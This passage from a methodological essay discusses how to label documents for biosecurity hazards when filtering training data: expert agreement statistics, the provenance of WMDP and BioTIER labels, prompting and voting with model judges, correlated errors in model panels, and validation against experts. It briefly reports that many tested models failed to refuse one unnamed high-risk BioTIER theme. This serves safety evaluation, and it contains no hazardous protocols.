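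So kappas from two samples can be compared only if hazards are about equally common in both, and a fixed scale that labels some values "good" is of little use. When hazards are rare, as in the last row, more than half of one expert's flags lack the other's support, and anyone relying on a single expert needs to know that. This is a good reason not to report percent agreement instead of kappa, as some people prefer to do because they consider kappa misleading for rare classes. The share of matching flags is the easiest of these figures to interpret. If both experts flag the same $a$ documents and only one expert flags each of another $b$, the share averages $2a/(2a+b)$ across the two experts, which gives $20/40$ for the first table.

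Kappa is also unstable when hazards are rare. In the first table, it depends almost entirely on the 30 documents that at least one expert flagged. Kappa would have been 0.64 if the experts had shared 13 flags instead of 10, and 0.34 if they had shared 7.

The obvious remedy is to put more hazardous documents in the reference set. The team can draw most of the set from documents that are more likely to be hazardous, such as those that match a keyword list, and add harmless documents that look much like hazardous ones. It then has to record how it chose each document, because agreement on such a set will differ from agreement on the corpus.

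How disagreements are settled affects the labels as much as the choice of documents does. In the first table, both experts flag 10 documents and at least one expert flags 30, so prevalence is 1% if the team requires two flags and 3% if it requires only one. An adjudicator who never overrules both experts will reach a figure between 1% and 3%, so the adjudicator's leanings can change the estimate by up to a factor of three.

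### Two cases from medicine

Moll and colleagues' figures show the same effect with real experts. They sorted their questions into three levels of difficulty and tested them on patients from their own hospital in Munich and on records from MIMIC-IV, a public database. The third column below is calculated from their other two figures with the formula for kappa and does not appear in their paper.

| Questions | Percent agreement | Implied chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
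|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, looking up one record | 83.3% | 46% | 0.69 |
| Munich, combining several dates | 74.6% | 37% | 0.60 |
| Munich, applying several criteria | 61.4% | 10% | 0.57 |
| MIMIC-IV, looking up one record | 75.0% | 62% | 0.34 |

The oncologists agreed on about 75% of questions in both the second and the last rows, but kappa was 0.60 in one and 0.34 in the other, the MIMIC-IV lookups. Moll and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the fact that 72.5% of the MIMIC-IV answers were "False", so two people could agree often without reading carefully. The hardest Munich questions had the lowest percent agreement of the four groups but a much higher kappa than the MIMIC-IV lookups. But the MIMIC-IV kappa comes from only 40 questions, so a few different answers would have changed it noticeably.

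The breast cancer study has a similar conflict but resolves it differently. Krippendorff's alpha for its multiple-choice questions was only 0.34, although at least two of the three experts agreed in 310 of 336 cases (92%). *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* treats the low alpha as a distortion caused by having so few raters per question and uses its own measures instead. That may be partly right, but much of the 92% could arise by chance. If three people picked at random among three equally popular options, at least two would agree 78% of the time. With a yes-or-no label, at least two of the three would always agree. A biosecurity team with three annotators per document should therefore not cite majority agreement as evidence that its experts agree.

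The two studies show that trained specialists answering a fixed list of questions in their own field can disagree on a quarter or more of them. Neither study involved dangerous biology, so a developer can't use these figures to predict how often biosecurity experts would disagree.

### Why two experts disagree

An agreement figure does not show why experts disagreed, and different causes need different remedies. Suppose the bakery's two experts have finished the main round and disagree on 40 pages.

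Some disagreements are careless mistakes, as when one baker stopped reading before the recipe on the ninth screen. The team can estimate how common these mistakes are by mixing in some of the same pages a few weeks later, without telling the bakers, and counting how often each baker contradicts her own earlier label. Shorter sessions and double labeling reduce these mistakes, and most bakers will correct one as soon as they see the passage again.

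If many of the disagreements involve the same clause of the rubric, the clause is probably unclear. Perhaps one baker took "gives the temperature" to include "a warm kitchen". The team has to rewrite the clause and relabel the pages it affects, including those the bakers happened to agree on.

Other disagreements arise because one expert knows something the other doesn't. One baker may think a page reveals a trade secret, while another knows that the same text has been in a standard cookbook since the 1970s and can settle the matter by showing the cookbook. Such disagreements will be common in biosecurity, because a document's hazard depends partly on what else is easy to find.

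On the remaining pages, the bakers agree about every fact and still give different labels. Both accept that a page contains half the method, but one thinks a competitor could work out the rest and the other doubts it. More care or a better reference library won't settle the disagreement, which depends on how cautious the rubric should be. That is a policy decision, and the developer should make it openly instead of leaving it to whichever expert adjudicates.

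The team can separate these causes more easily if the rubric has experts answer three factual questions before giving a verdict: whether the page contains a working method, whether the method is easy to find elsewhere, and how much harm it could do. Two experts who differ only on the amount of harm have a different kind of disagreement from two who differ on whether the page contains a working method.

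Moll and colleagues had their adjudicator classify each of the 143 settled cases. In 56 of them, the two answers meant the same thing in different words. In 52, one oncologist had made an error or omission too small to affect treatment. Another 10 involved an ambiguous question or record, and only 12 were differences that could have changed a patient's care. A biosecurity team may not see so favorable a breakdown, because the oncologists could answer in free text and with lists of dates, which leaves room for harmless differences in wording, whereas any disagreement over a yes-or-no hazard label changes the label.

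### The record on research of concern

Biologists were deciding which research is dangerous long before anyone needed labels for training data. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reviews a decade of these efforts. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors agreed on voluntary guidelines for handling papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit. The same year, a report from the US National Academies listed seven broad kinds of experiment that deserved a security review. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, proposed the category of dual-use research of concern, for work that one could reasonably expect others to misuse directly.

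Reviewers then flagged very few submissions. The journals of the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts for additional security review. Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014. Rappert finds this remarkable because the United States was spending billions of dollars more on biodefense over the same period, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

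These counts could mean that dangerous research is extremely rare or that the reviewers missed most of it. Rappert points to weaknesses in how institutions identified and assessed risks, and to a lack of information about the outcomes of their reviews. Several scientific bodies argued at the time that researchers knew little about how others might misuse their work, yet NSABB's proposal relied on those researchers to make the first assessment. Without an independent set of reference labels, nobody can calculate the reviewers' sensitivity.

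The counts also don't measure agreement. Nature Publishing Group's rate was about twice that of the microbiology journals, but the two publishers screened different papers and recorded different things. Percent agreement would have been useless here because so few papers were flagged. If two reviewers had each flagged 3 of the same 16,000 manuscripts but none in common, they would still have agreed on 99.96% of them, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been about zero.

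In one case, two groups of experts reviewed the same two manuscripts and disagreed about whether to withhold the methods. The manuscripts, submitted by two teams in late 2011, described the spread of a modified bird flu virus, H5N1, between ferrets. NSABB recommended publishing them without certain details. In February 2012, a meeting convened by the World Health Organization concluded that the journals should publish both in full, after working out how to present the work to the public. The comparison is loose because the second group had heard additional information that was not public, and because both groups were deciding what to do with the papers, not whether they were dangerous.

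Rappert also describes a deeper disagreement among experts in those years over how great a threat research posed at all, which arose because they differed on which harms mattered and what the history of biological attacks implied. Boddie and co-authors used the Delphi method in 2015 to study expert views on the risk of bioweapons. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The record of each round shows how far apart the experts began, and a labeling team can get the same benefit by saving every round of its review.

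Two experts could disagree completely about the chance of an attack and still label every page the same way, if the rubric covers only what the page contains. They are more likely to label pages differently if they must flag anything "dangerous", because each will then apply her own idea of how much risk is too much.

### What "expert-labeled" has meant

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter classifier partly on papers about dual-use biology and papers about general biology, which they describe as "expert-labeled". The positive examples came from WMDP, and its makers describe a different process from the expert reading and labeling of each paper that the phrase suggests.

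Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew both collections from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The positive examples are the "forget" set, the papers on which the exam questions were based. For the "retain" set, they sampled papers across general biology, excluding those in the forget set and any that matched keywords taken from the benchmark's topic names. In describing the two collections, they do not mention any expert judging individual papers.

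The size of the forget set also makes such a reading unlikely. The set has 24,453 papers, and the benchmark has 1,520 biology questions by Li and colleagues' count, or 1,273 in the version that the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used. That is 16 to 19 papers per question. Reading every paper once, at five minutes each, would take about 2,040 hours and cost about $132,000 at Mercor's lowest rate. The whole benchmark, including chemistry and cybersecurity, cost about $200,000.

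The experts concentrated on the questions, and at least two from different organizations checked each one for quality. Li and colleagues also asked specialists to flag questions that might reveal sensitive information, and excluded a question as soon as one specialist flagged it. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for the same problem. The process removed 122 biology questions.

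Li and colleagues later used those 122 questions as a private test. Two language models scored about as well on them as on the public questions, both before and after a procedure meant to erase the knowledge. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. Nobody tested the labels on 24,453 papers this way, so the result is not evidence about them.

A positive label means that a paper was used in writing the exam, while a negative label means only that a paper is on a general topic and lacks certain keywords. Li and colleagues wanted to give researchers a broad body of text for experiments in erasing knowledge, and the labels suited that purpose. They are less suitable for testing a labeler. Suppose the bakery's positive examples were pages that somebody had consulted while writing a sourdough quiz, and its negative examples were random cookery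 pages without the word "sourdough". A labeler that only searched for that word would score very well. It would also wrongly flag a review of a sourdough café, but the test would miss this error because the negative examples contain nothing like that review. Some of the consulted pages may also be harmless background, and a labeler that correctly left them unflagged would lose marks.

For the benchmark's cybersecurity collection, Li and colleagues did have passages rated individually, but by Mixtral, an open-weight language model. It rated each passage from 0 to 10 on how much usable detail it gave about attacking computers, and they kept those rated 9 or higher. The instructions distinguished text that would enable an attack from text that merely discusses one, which isn't possible when papers are chosen only by topic.

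The handwritten prompts and consensus review in *BioTIER* bring it much closer to what a reader would expect from expert labels. After the first batch, Marshall and colleagues looked for gaps in coverage and had the specialists write more prompts to fill them. These prompts went through the same review. Of the 24 harmless themes, 10 were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary, so the set includes difficult borderline cases that a keyword rule would have excluded.

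Two things limit what the 542 prompts can tell us about labeling documents. The writers knew which category they were writing for, so reviewers were confirming an intended label, which a web page doesn't have. The consensus rule also hides disagreement. If reviewers had started with 700 prompts and discarded 158 because they could not agree, the final 542 would look the same as if they had agreed on every prompt. The discarded prompts would be the most useful for learning how far experts differ.

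Marshall and colleagues placed one theme, which they do not name for safety reasons, in their benchmark's highest-risk set. Most of the 52 language models they tested answered every question in it, and it accounted for 42–45% of the high-risk and dual-use questions that the four strictest models failed to refuse. Marshall and colleagues call it a blind spot in the models' safeguards. That may well be correct, but the developers' own experts might instead have considered the theme and judged it less dangerous. The reviewers' first votes would help distinguish these explanations. If the reviewers initially disagreed about the theme, the case for a blind spot would be weaker than if they had all placed it in the highest-risk set immediately.

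The labels also depend on who is asking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* recommends answering the 149 dual-use questions for verified researchers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tests a model called Beam on this benchmark, therefore describes it as measuring refusals under one policy for general users. Decisions about training data cannot vary by user, because a document is either in the corpus or out of it for everyone who later uses the model. An expert might withhold a page from the public but give it to a colleague, so the rubric needs to state which reader the label is for.

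## Prompting a model to label documents

A prompt for a model judge contains the rubric, the document, instructions on how to answer, and sometimes a few documents that already have labels. Changing any of these can change thousands of labels. Researchers have tested few of these choices separately, and much of what they know comes from the similar task of deciding which papers belong in a literature review. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) reports that models do this task about as well as non-experts, and that the results depend heavily on how clear the criteria are and how the prompt is structured.

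Three projects made these choices very differently. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dual-use research on bioRxiv, a public server where biologists post papers before peer review. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested ways to keep a model from learning a subject, and labeled web documents for medical content as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) labeled questions to a chatbot and its answers to train a safety filter for finance, medicine and law.

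| | Sharma and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labeled | Titles and abstracts | Web documents | Questions and answers |
| Form of the answer | 17 scores from 0 to 5 | One of five subjects | One of 14 categories |
| Repeats | One model, average of three runs | One model, majority of five runs | Three models, at least two in agreement |
| Human check | None on a large scale | 300 documents | Financial test items |

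### The question and its borderline cases

With the simplest prompt, the developer asks the model whether the document is hazardous, yes or no. The answers are easy to compare with expert labels, but they don't show why the model flagged a document. If the developer instead asks for a score on each of several criteria, the scores show which one caused the flag, and the developer can move the threshold later without paying for new labels.

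Each extra criterion also adds a chance of flagging a harmless document. Sharma and colleagues flagged a paper if it reached the threshold on any of 17 criteria. If each criterion wrongly flagged 1% of harmless papers, independently of the others, then $1 - 0.99^{17}$, or about 16%, of harmless papers would get at least one flag. Real criteria overlap, so they will often wrongly flag the same papers, and the true figure would be lower. Still, a developer who adds criteria may need a higher threshold on each.

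Glarou and Jaggi asked the model to choose one of five subjects: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology or other. They only needed to know whether a document was medical, and treated the other four answers as a no. The extra classes give the model a suitable label for documents that are close to medical, such as an article about kennel cough in dogs.

Their prompt also listed what counts as medical and what doesn't, and told the model to judge a document by its subject rather than its vocabulary. Some entries settle cases on which careful annotators could easily disagree. For example, human virology counts as medical, but public health and epidemiology don't. Without the lists, the model would have to decide such cases itself, and it might decide them differently from one document to the next.

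To catch more hazards, Sharma and colleagues told their model to count indirect evidence, such as an experimental setup that implies a concern not stated in the abstract. Clear indirect evidence was enough for a score of 3, the threshold for a flag. O'Brien and colleagues told their model to treat borderline text as hazardous. Such a rule makes sense if missing a hazard is worse than deleting a harmless page, but it can change a large share of the labels. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Glarou and Jaggi report how many labels their borderline rules changed.

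### Worked examples and written reasoning

A worked example is a document included in the prompt with its correct label. Worked examples can show the model how to apply a rule, but a one-sided set can mislead it. The abridged prompts that Sharma and colleagues published contain only examples of papers that deserve high scores. Without an example of an alarming-sounding paper that scores zero, a model may give papers high scores just because they sound alarming.

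The examples in *EXPGUARD* show the model that a text's topic doesn't determine its label. Before labeling a chatbot's answers, the model saw five sample exchanges. In three, the question was harmful, and the chatbot gave a harmful answer in one, refused in another, and gave a safe educational answer in the third. In the other two, the question was harmless, and the chatbot gave a harmful answer in one and a harmless answer in the other. A model that judged each answer only by its question would mislabel three of the five. For the bakery in the earlier sections, the equivalent would be a review of a sourdough café, labeled harmless, next to a page, labeled harmful, that reveals the method without using the word "sourdough". Documents used as examples can't also be in the test set, because the model has already seen their labels.

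Choi and colleagues also made the models write out their reasoning before giving a category. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the reasoning can change the label only if it is written first. In the prompts from Sharma and colleagues, the score comes first, followed by a line of evidence that can still help a person check the score.

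Plausible reasoning can also lead to a doubtful label. One published example in *EXPGUARD* is a question about how to press on the wrist in a standard test for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models labeled the question harmful, each giving a plausible warning about untrained people, so a majority vote would have labeled it harmful even though the third model labeled it harmless. Choi and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing kinds of training data, but they didn't remove the reasoning step, so those tests don't show how much the reasoning helped.

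### Uncertain answers and long documents

If the model has to answer yes or no, the team can't tell its guesses from its other labels. An "unsure" option lets the team send doubtful documents to an expert instead. If the model answered "unsure" for 2% of 75,000 documents, experts would need 125 hours to read them, which would cost about $8,100 at Mercor's lowest rate. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for literature reviews, in which the model gives a second opinion and flags borderline papers for people. The models in that study did reveal human mistakes that could have made the review miss relevant evidence, but according to the paper, measuring the benefit would take a separate study.

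A model that can answer "unsure" might do so too rarely to help, or so often that the experts still have to label most of the documents. The team should test the option on the reference set first. The team also has to store "unsure" separately from a refusal or an empty reply, since only "unsure" is a judgment about the document.

A model may be given only part of a long document. Sharma and colleagues, for example, supplied only titles and abstracts, and acknowledge that the details most important for judging dual-use risk are usually in the full methods, supplements and code. A low score therefore means that the abstract showed little sign of risk, but the paper might still contain a detailed protocol.

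A common shortcut with web pages is to cut off the text after a fixed length. A baker who stops reading one page before reaching the recipe on its ninth screen might read the next page to the end, but a model with a short cutoff would miss the recipe on every page with the same layout.

The team can instead split each document and label the pieces, but false alarms then add up, as they do with many criteria. With 20 pieces and a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, about 18% of harmless documents would have at least one flagged piece. A method that runs across two pieces may also look harmless in both. Glarou and Jaggi split documents for their filter classifier and averaged the numerical representations of the pieces, so that every part of the text had some influence. Averaging can miss hazards, however, because one hazardous paragraph hardly changes the average of a long, otherwise harmless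 document. Glarou and Jaggi do not state a cutoff for the model that supplied the labels.

### Seventeen scores for a thousand preprints

Sharma and colleagues started with 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. They searched the titles and abstracts for keywords from American and international biosecurity policies, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. They then took the 1,000 most recent of these.

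OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then scored each title and abstract on the 17 criteria. Nine of the criteria cover dual-use research of concern, and three cover pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues defined the other five to measure how much technical detail a paper discloses. They ran the scoring three times and averaged the results, changing the order of the criteria each time because an early score can pull later ones toward it. They flagged any paper with an average of at least 3 on any criterion.

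This flagged 232 papers, or 23.2%. The pandemic criteria flagged 142 papers, the dual-use criteria 114 and the disclosure criteria 53, with some papers in more than one group. The sample included only recent papers that contained a keyword, so 23.2% is not an estimate for bioRxiv as a whole.

As a check, Sharma and colleagues scored two sets of papers that should have contained almost nothing of concern. One was 500 random papers from the bioRxiv papers without a keyword, which averaged 0.020 across all 17 criteria. The other was 500 random papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, which averaged 0.001. The 1,000 selected papers averaged 1.162.

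These controls are useful but easy to pass. The statistical test compared each average with 2.5, the average for random guessing, so a program that gave every paper a zero would have passed. The contrast with the selected papers is more informative. But the bioRxiv controls contained none of the keywords, so their low scores don't show how the model would score a harmless paper about a listed pathogen. A hundred vaccine papers that experts had judged harmless would be a much harder test. The study also included no papers that experts had judged hazardous, so it couldn't measure how many hazards the model missed.

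OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the same 1,000 papers and averaged 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average of 1.162. A threshold of 3 probably doesn't mean the same thing for both models, and a developer who switched from GPT-4.1 to gpt-oss-120b without resetting it would probably get far fewer flags. Only expert labels could show which model was more accurate. The paper also doesn't state which model scored the control papers, so readers can't tell which average to compare the controls with.

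The figure of 1.162 is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's results. Sharma and colleagues report that most individual scores were zero and few reached even 1, so the average could hardly be above 1. One possible explanation is that their prompt told the model to leave out zeros, and the average was taken before the software filled them in, which would make it too high. The gap between the models is a good reason to retest a threshold after changing models, but the exact size of the gap may not be reliable.

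### A model that agrees with itself

Sharma and colleagues also measured agreement among the three runs using Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure from the previous section. For GPT-4.1, alpha ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the criteria. Eight of the 17 criteria reached about 0.67, which Krippendorff regards as the minimum for tentative conclusions, but none reached the 0.80 he recommends for reliable ones. Sharma and colleagues attribute the two lowest values, both for disclosure criteria, partly to their own unclear definitions.

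For gpt-oss-120b the range was 0.25 to 0.84, and the two models were not always consistent on the same criteria. On one criterion, GPT-4.1 had an alpha of 0.80 and gpt-oss-120b had 0.52, while on another the figures were 0.66 and 0.83. A rubric that gives stable labels with one model may therefore need rewriting for another. Such detail is rare even in literature screening, where most studies report only overall performance, according to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*

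A low alpha means some labels must be wrong, because they change from run to run. Here the changes could come from the order of the criteria, which differed in each run, from ordinary randomness, or from both. Running the same order twice would have separated the two effects.

A high alpha is weaker evidence. A model that gave a 5 to every abstract containing the word "virus" and a 0 to the rest would have a perfect alpha but be useless for judging hazard. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no large-scale human validation and that the scores reflect "algorithmic consensus". They plan to compare the scores with expert labels in later work.

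### What repeated votes can fix

Glarou and Jaggi used repeated runs to improve the labels. They had Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, label 50,000 randomly chosen web documents five times each, and they used the majority answer as the label. On 300 documents that they had labeled by hand, the model's F1 score was 0.89. Figures they give for their filter imply that about 9% of the text was medical, so the 300 documents probably included only about 27 medical ones. Three misses and three false alarms would produce that score. They do not report the score for a single run, so the benefit of voting is unknown.

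Suppose a model labels 1,000 of the bakery's pages. On 950 of them it gives the wrong answer in 5% of runs, at random. The other 50 pages are family memoirs that tell the method as a story, and the model gets them wrong every time. On one of the 950 pages, the chance that at least three of five runs are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k} \approx 0.0012$$

so voting removes nearly all of the random errors.

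| | One run | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 950 ordinary pages | about 48 | about 1 |
| Errors on the 50 memoirs | 50 | 50 |
| Total | about 98 | about 51 |

Voting over a hundred runs would still mislabel the 50 memoirs. It makes the labels almost perfectly repeatable, but 5% of them are still wrong. A filter classifier trained on these labels would learn not to filter out memoirs.

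Voting requires some randomness in the model's answers. Most models have a temperature setting that controls this, and at zero the runs will be nearly identical, so extra runs add almost nothing. Five runs cost five times as much as one, but the first section's estimate would still put the total below $3,500 for 75,000 documents.

The rule for combining runs can also affect the outcome. A paper with scores of 5, 2 and 2 has an average of 3, so Sharma and colleagues would flag it even though two of its three scores are below the threshold. A majority vote would leave it unflagged.

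### Panels of models from different developers

Repeated runs of one model share its systematic errors, so an obvious improvement is to use several models. Choi and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max. They chose models from different developers to make it less likely that all three models would misread the same technical term. They kept an item only if at least two models put it in the same category.

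How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, the panel carries about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

independent judges. With no correlation, nine judges count as nine. If they always err together, $\bar{\rho}$ is 1 and they count as one. However large the panel grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ never exceeds $1/\bar{\rho}$.

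Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7%, below its best member's 84.2%.

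All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of these mistakes may be matters of opinion, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree. But when he adjusted for how much people disagreed on each item, that disagreement explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

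Stronger models may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Using two styles of prompt did not make a panel's errors more independent either.

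Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On that test, though, the larger panel was less accurate than the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second test, about safety, the larger panel was more accurate than the three (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues point out that the effective number of judges does not predict a panel's accuracy, and they recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule.

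Neither study used biology documents or a hazard rubric, so the correlations could be quite different for this kind of labeling. However, any gaps in the rubric will be a source of shared error, because every model on the panel uses the same one.

Choi and colleagues report high agreement with experts, with a kappa of 0.89 for questions and 0.98 for answers. The experts were co-authors with banking experience, and they checked only the financial part of the test set. They also audited the models' labels instead of starting from unlabeled text, which tends to raise agreement. I would not take these figures as evidence of how well a panel would label virology documents.

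### Disputed documents

The agreement rule in *EXPGUARD* removed 4.8% of the generated financial, medical and legal items. Some of these may have been clearly harmful, because the rule drops an item that all three models consider harmful if each puts it in a different category. If 1% of a corpus is hazardous, a similar rule that removed 4.8% of it would discard nearly five times as many documents as there are hazardous ones, and could therefore remove a large part of the hazardous documents the developer is looking for.

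Dropping disputed documents also makes a test set easier than the corpus. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are borderline, and a filter classifier correctly labels 98% of the clear documents and 60% of the borderline ones. It makes 58 mistakes, an error rate of 5.8%. If the panel disagrees on 80 of the borderline documents and the team drops them, the classifier makes 26 mistakes on the remaining 920, an error rate of 2.8%. The measured error rate falls by about half even though the classifier hasn't changed and the corpus still contains borderline documents.

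The team can keep these documents and mark them as disputed, then have experts label all of them or a random sample. If it leaves them out of the training data because their labels are too unreliable, it should still keep them in the test set.

### Records for tracing a label

Months after a document is labeled, someone may need to find out why it received that label. They need a record of how the label arose, and ideally should be able to reproduce the label.

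| Record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Model version | The full name and release date, and the date of labeling, because a hosted model can change under the same name |
| Prompt | The complete text, including the rubric, any worked examples and the order of the criteria in each run |
| Settings | The temperature, the number of runs, the threshold and the rule for combining answers |
| Truncation rule | The maximum length, and which part of the document the model read |
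| Refusals | Every blocked, refused or unreadable reply, stored separately from "harmless" and "unsure" |

A labeling team should keep each run's original answer as well as the final label, so that it can measure agreement between runs and try different thresholds. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) proposes a reporting checklist for studies that use models to screen literature, which authors would complete and submit with their papers. The team could fill in a similar form before each large batch.

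*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* has two mistakes that show why such records are useful. Several criteria are named differently in the rubric and the table of alpha values, so readers can't always tell which criterion a value describes. The table also lists gpt-oss-120b as reaching 0.67 on 10 criteria, but only five of the listed values are that high. Readers can find this second mistake because Sharma and colleagues published the value for each criterion.

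A team that can't publish its prompt because the rubric is restricted can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. The hash is a short code computed from the prompt's text, and changing a single character of the text would almost certainly change the code. The hash doesn't reveal the rubric, but an auditor with access to the prompt can use it to confirm that the prompt is the one the team used.

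## Comparing model labels with expert labels

Once a team has reference labels from experts and a prompt that seems to work, it needs to check whether the model's labels are good enough for documents that no expert will read. It can have experts and the model label the same documents and count how often their labels match. The result depends heavily on which documents the team chose, what the experts knew when they read them, and how often the experts agree with each other.

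### Choosing and labeling the test documents

The test documents should come from the corpus that the developer wants to filter, because a good score on synthetic documents may not carry over to that corpus, as Anthropic found. They also have to be new, because a model will do unusually well on documents that the team used to revise the prompt.

A random sample would contain too few hazardous documents, so the team has to add documents that are likely to be hazardous. If it adds only documents that the model flagged, the test will contain almost none of the hazardous documents that the model missed, and the model's sensitivity (the share of hazardous documents it flags) will look almost perfect. The team should instead divide the corpus into groups and sample from each, including the documents that nobody has reason to suspect.

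Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 invented documents, and the experts read 200 from each of three groups.

| Group | Documents in the corpus | Hazardous among the 200 read | Implied hazardous documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 2,000 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged, but containing a keyword | 8,000 | 4 | 160 |
| Not flagged, no keyword | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |

The model flagged 120 of the 124 documents that the experts found hazardous, or 97%. This raw figure is too high because each unflagged document the experts read represents 40 documents in the corpus, while each flagged one represents only 10. With those weights, the model flagged 1,200 of 1,360 hazardous documents, or 88%. The raw count understates specificity, the share of harmless documents left unflagged, which is 83% before weighting and 99% after.

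Even the 88% is optimistic. Finding no hazards in 200 documents is compatible with a true hazard rate of up to about 1.5%, or roughly 1,340 documents in a group of 90,000, so the sensitivity could be as low as 44%. If an expert read 2,000 documents from the third group and still found nothing, the lower limit would rise to about 80%, but the reading would take 167 hours. A faster approach is to split the third group using a different search method, such as a second model, and read more of the documents it ranks as suspicious.

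At least three experts should label each document independently, without seeing the model's label or knowing which group the document came from. The experts and the model should also read the same text. If the model's copy stops after 3,000 words and the experts' copy doesn't, they may disagree only because the hazardous passage comes after the cutoff.

The report should give sensitivity and specificity separately. On a balanced test, a model with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity has the same overall accuracy as one with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. But the first would delete a fifth of the harmless biology documents, while the second would leave a fifth of the hazardous ones in the corpus.

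Each figure also needs a confidence interval. A model that flags 45 of 50 hazardous documents has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it flags 180 of 200, the interval narrows to 85–93%. A perfect score needs an interval too. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a study of screening for risky genetic designs, notes that after zero false alarms on 100 harmless items, the true rate could still be as high as 2.95%. So 100 harmless documents are too few to confirm that a model's false-alarm rate is 1% or lower.

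These intervals assume that the items are independent, but many web pages are copies of one another. In an extreme example from the same paper, its screening software refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which puts the upper limit on its refusal rate at 1.03% if the plans are independent. But the plans came from only three templates, and nearly all of them used the same one with a different gene name filled in. If each template counts as one item, the upper limit is 63%. A labeling team should remove near-copies before drawing the sample, or treat each family of copies as one document when calculating the interval.

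### Why the target isn't 100%

Experts sometimes disagree, so the reasonable target is for the model to agree with them about as well as they agree with each other, but this comparison is easy to make unfairly.

A model can agree with the experts' majority vote more often than the experts agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose three experts each label 90% of documents correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82% of documents. A model that is also right on 90%, with independent mistakes, will agree with the majority vote of the three on 88%. The model's agreement rate is higher because it is compared with the majority vote, which is more accurate than any single expert.

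Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a fairer comparison in 2025, the alternative annotator test. It leaves out one expert and checks whether the model matches the remaining experts as well as the left-out expert does. The test requires at least three experts.

1. Leave out expert $j$.
2. For each document $i$, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label as the left-out expert, and the share who gave the same label as the model. For any labeler $a$, this score is

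$$S_{ij}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\mathbf{1}[a_i = h_{ki}]$$

where $a_i$ is that labeler's label, $h_{ki}$ is expert $k$'s label, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

3. Find the share of documents on which the model scores at least as well as the left-out expert, $\rho^{\text{model}}_j$, and the share on which the expert scores at least as well as the model, $\rho^{\text{expert}}_j$. A tie counts toward both.
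4. Test statistically whether the model trails by less than a chosen margin, that is, whether $\rho^{\text{expert}}_j - \rho^{\text{model}}_j < \varepsilon$. The margin allows for the model's lower cost, and Calderon and co-authors suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts.
5. Repeat this for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the experts.

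For example, suppose three bakers and a model each label 100 web pages by whether they reveal the bakery's sourdough method. The team leaves out the first baker's labels, and the other two bakers agree on 84 pages.

| Pages on which the other two bakers agree | Number |
|---|---|
| First baker and model both match them | 70 |
| Only the first baker matches them | 8 |
| Only the model matches them | 4 |
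| Neither matches them | 2 |

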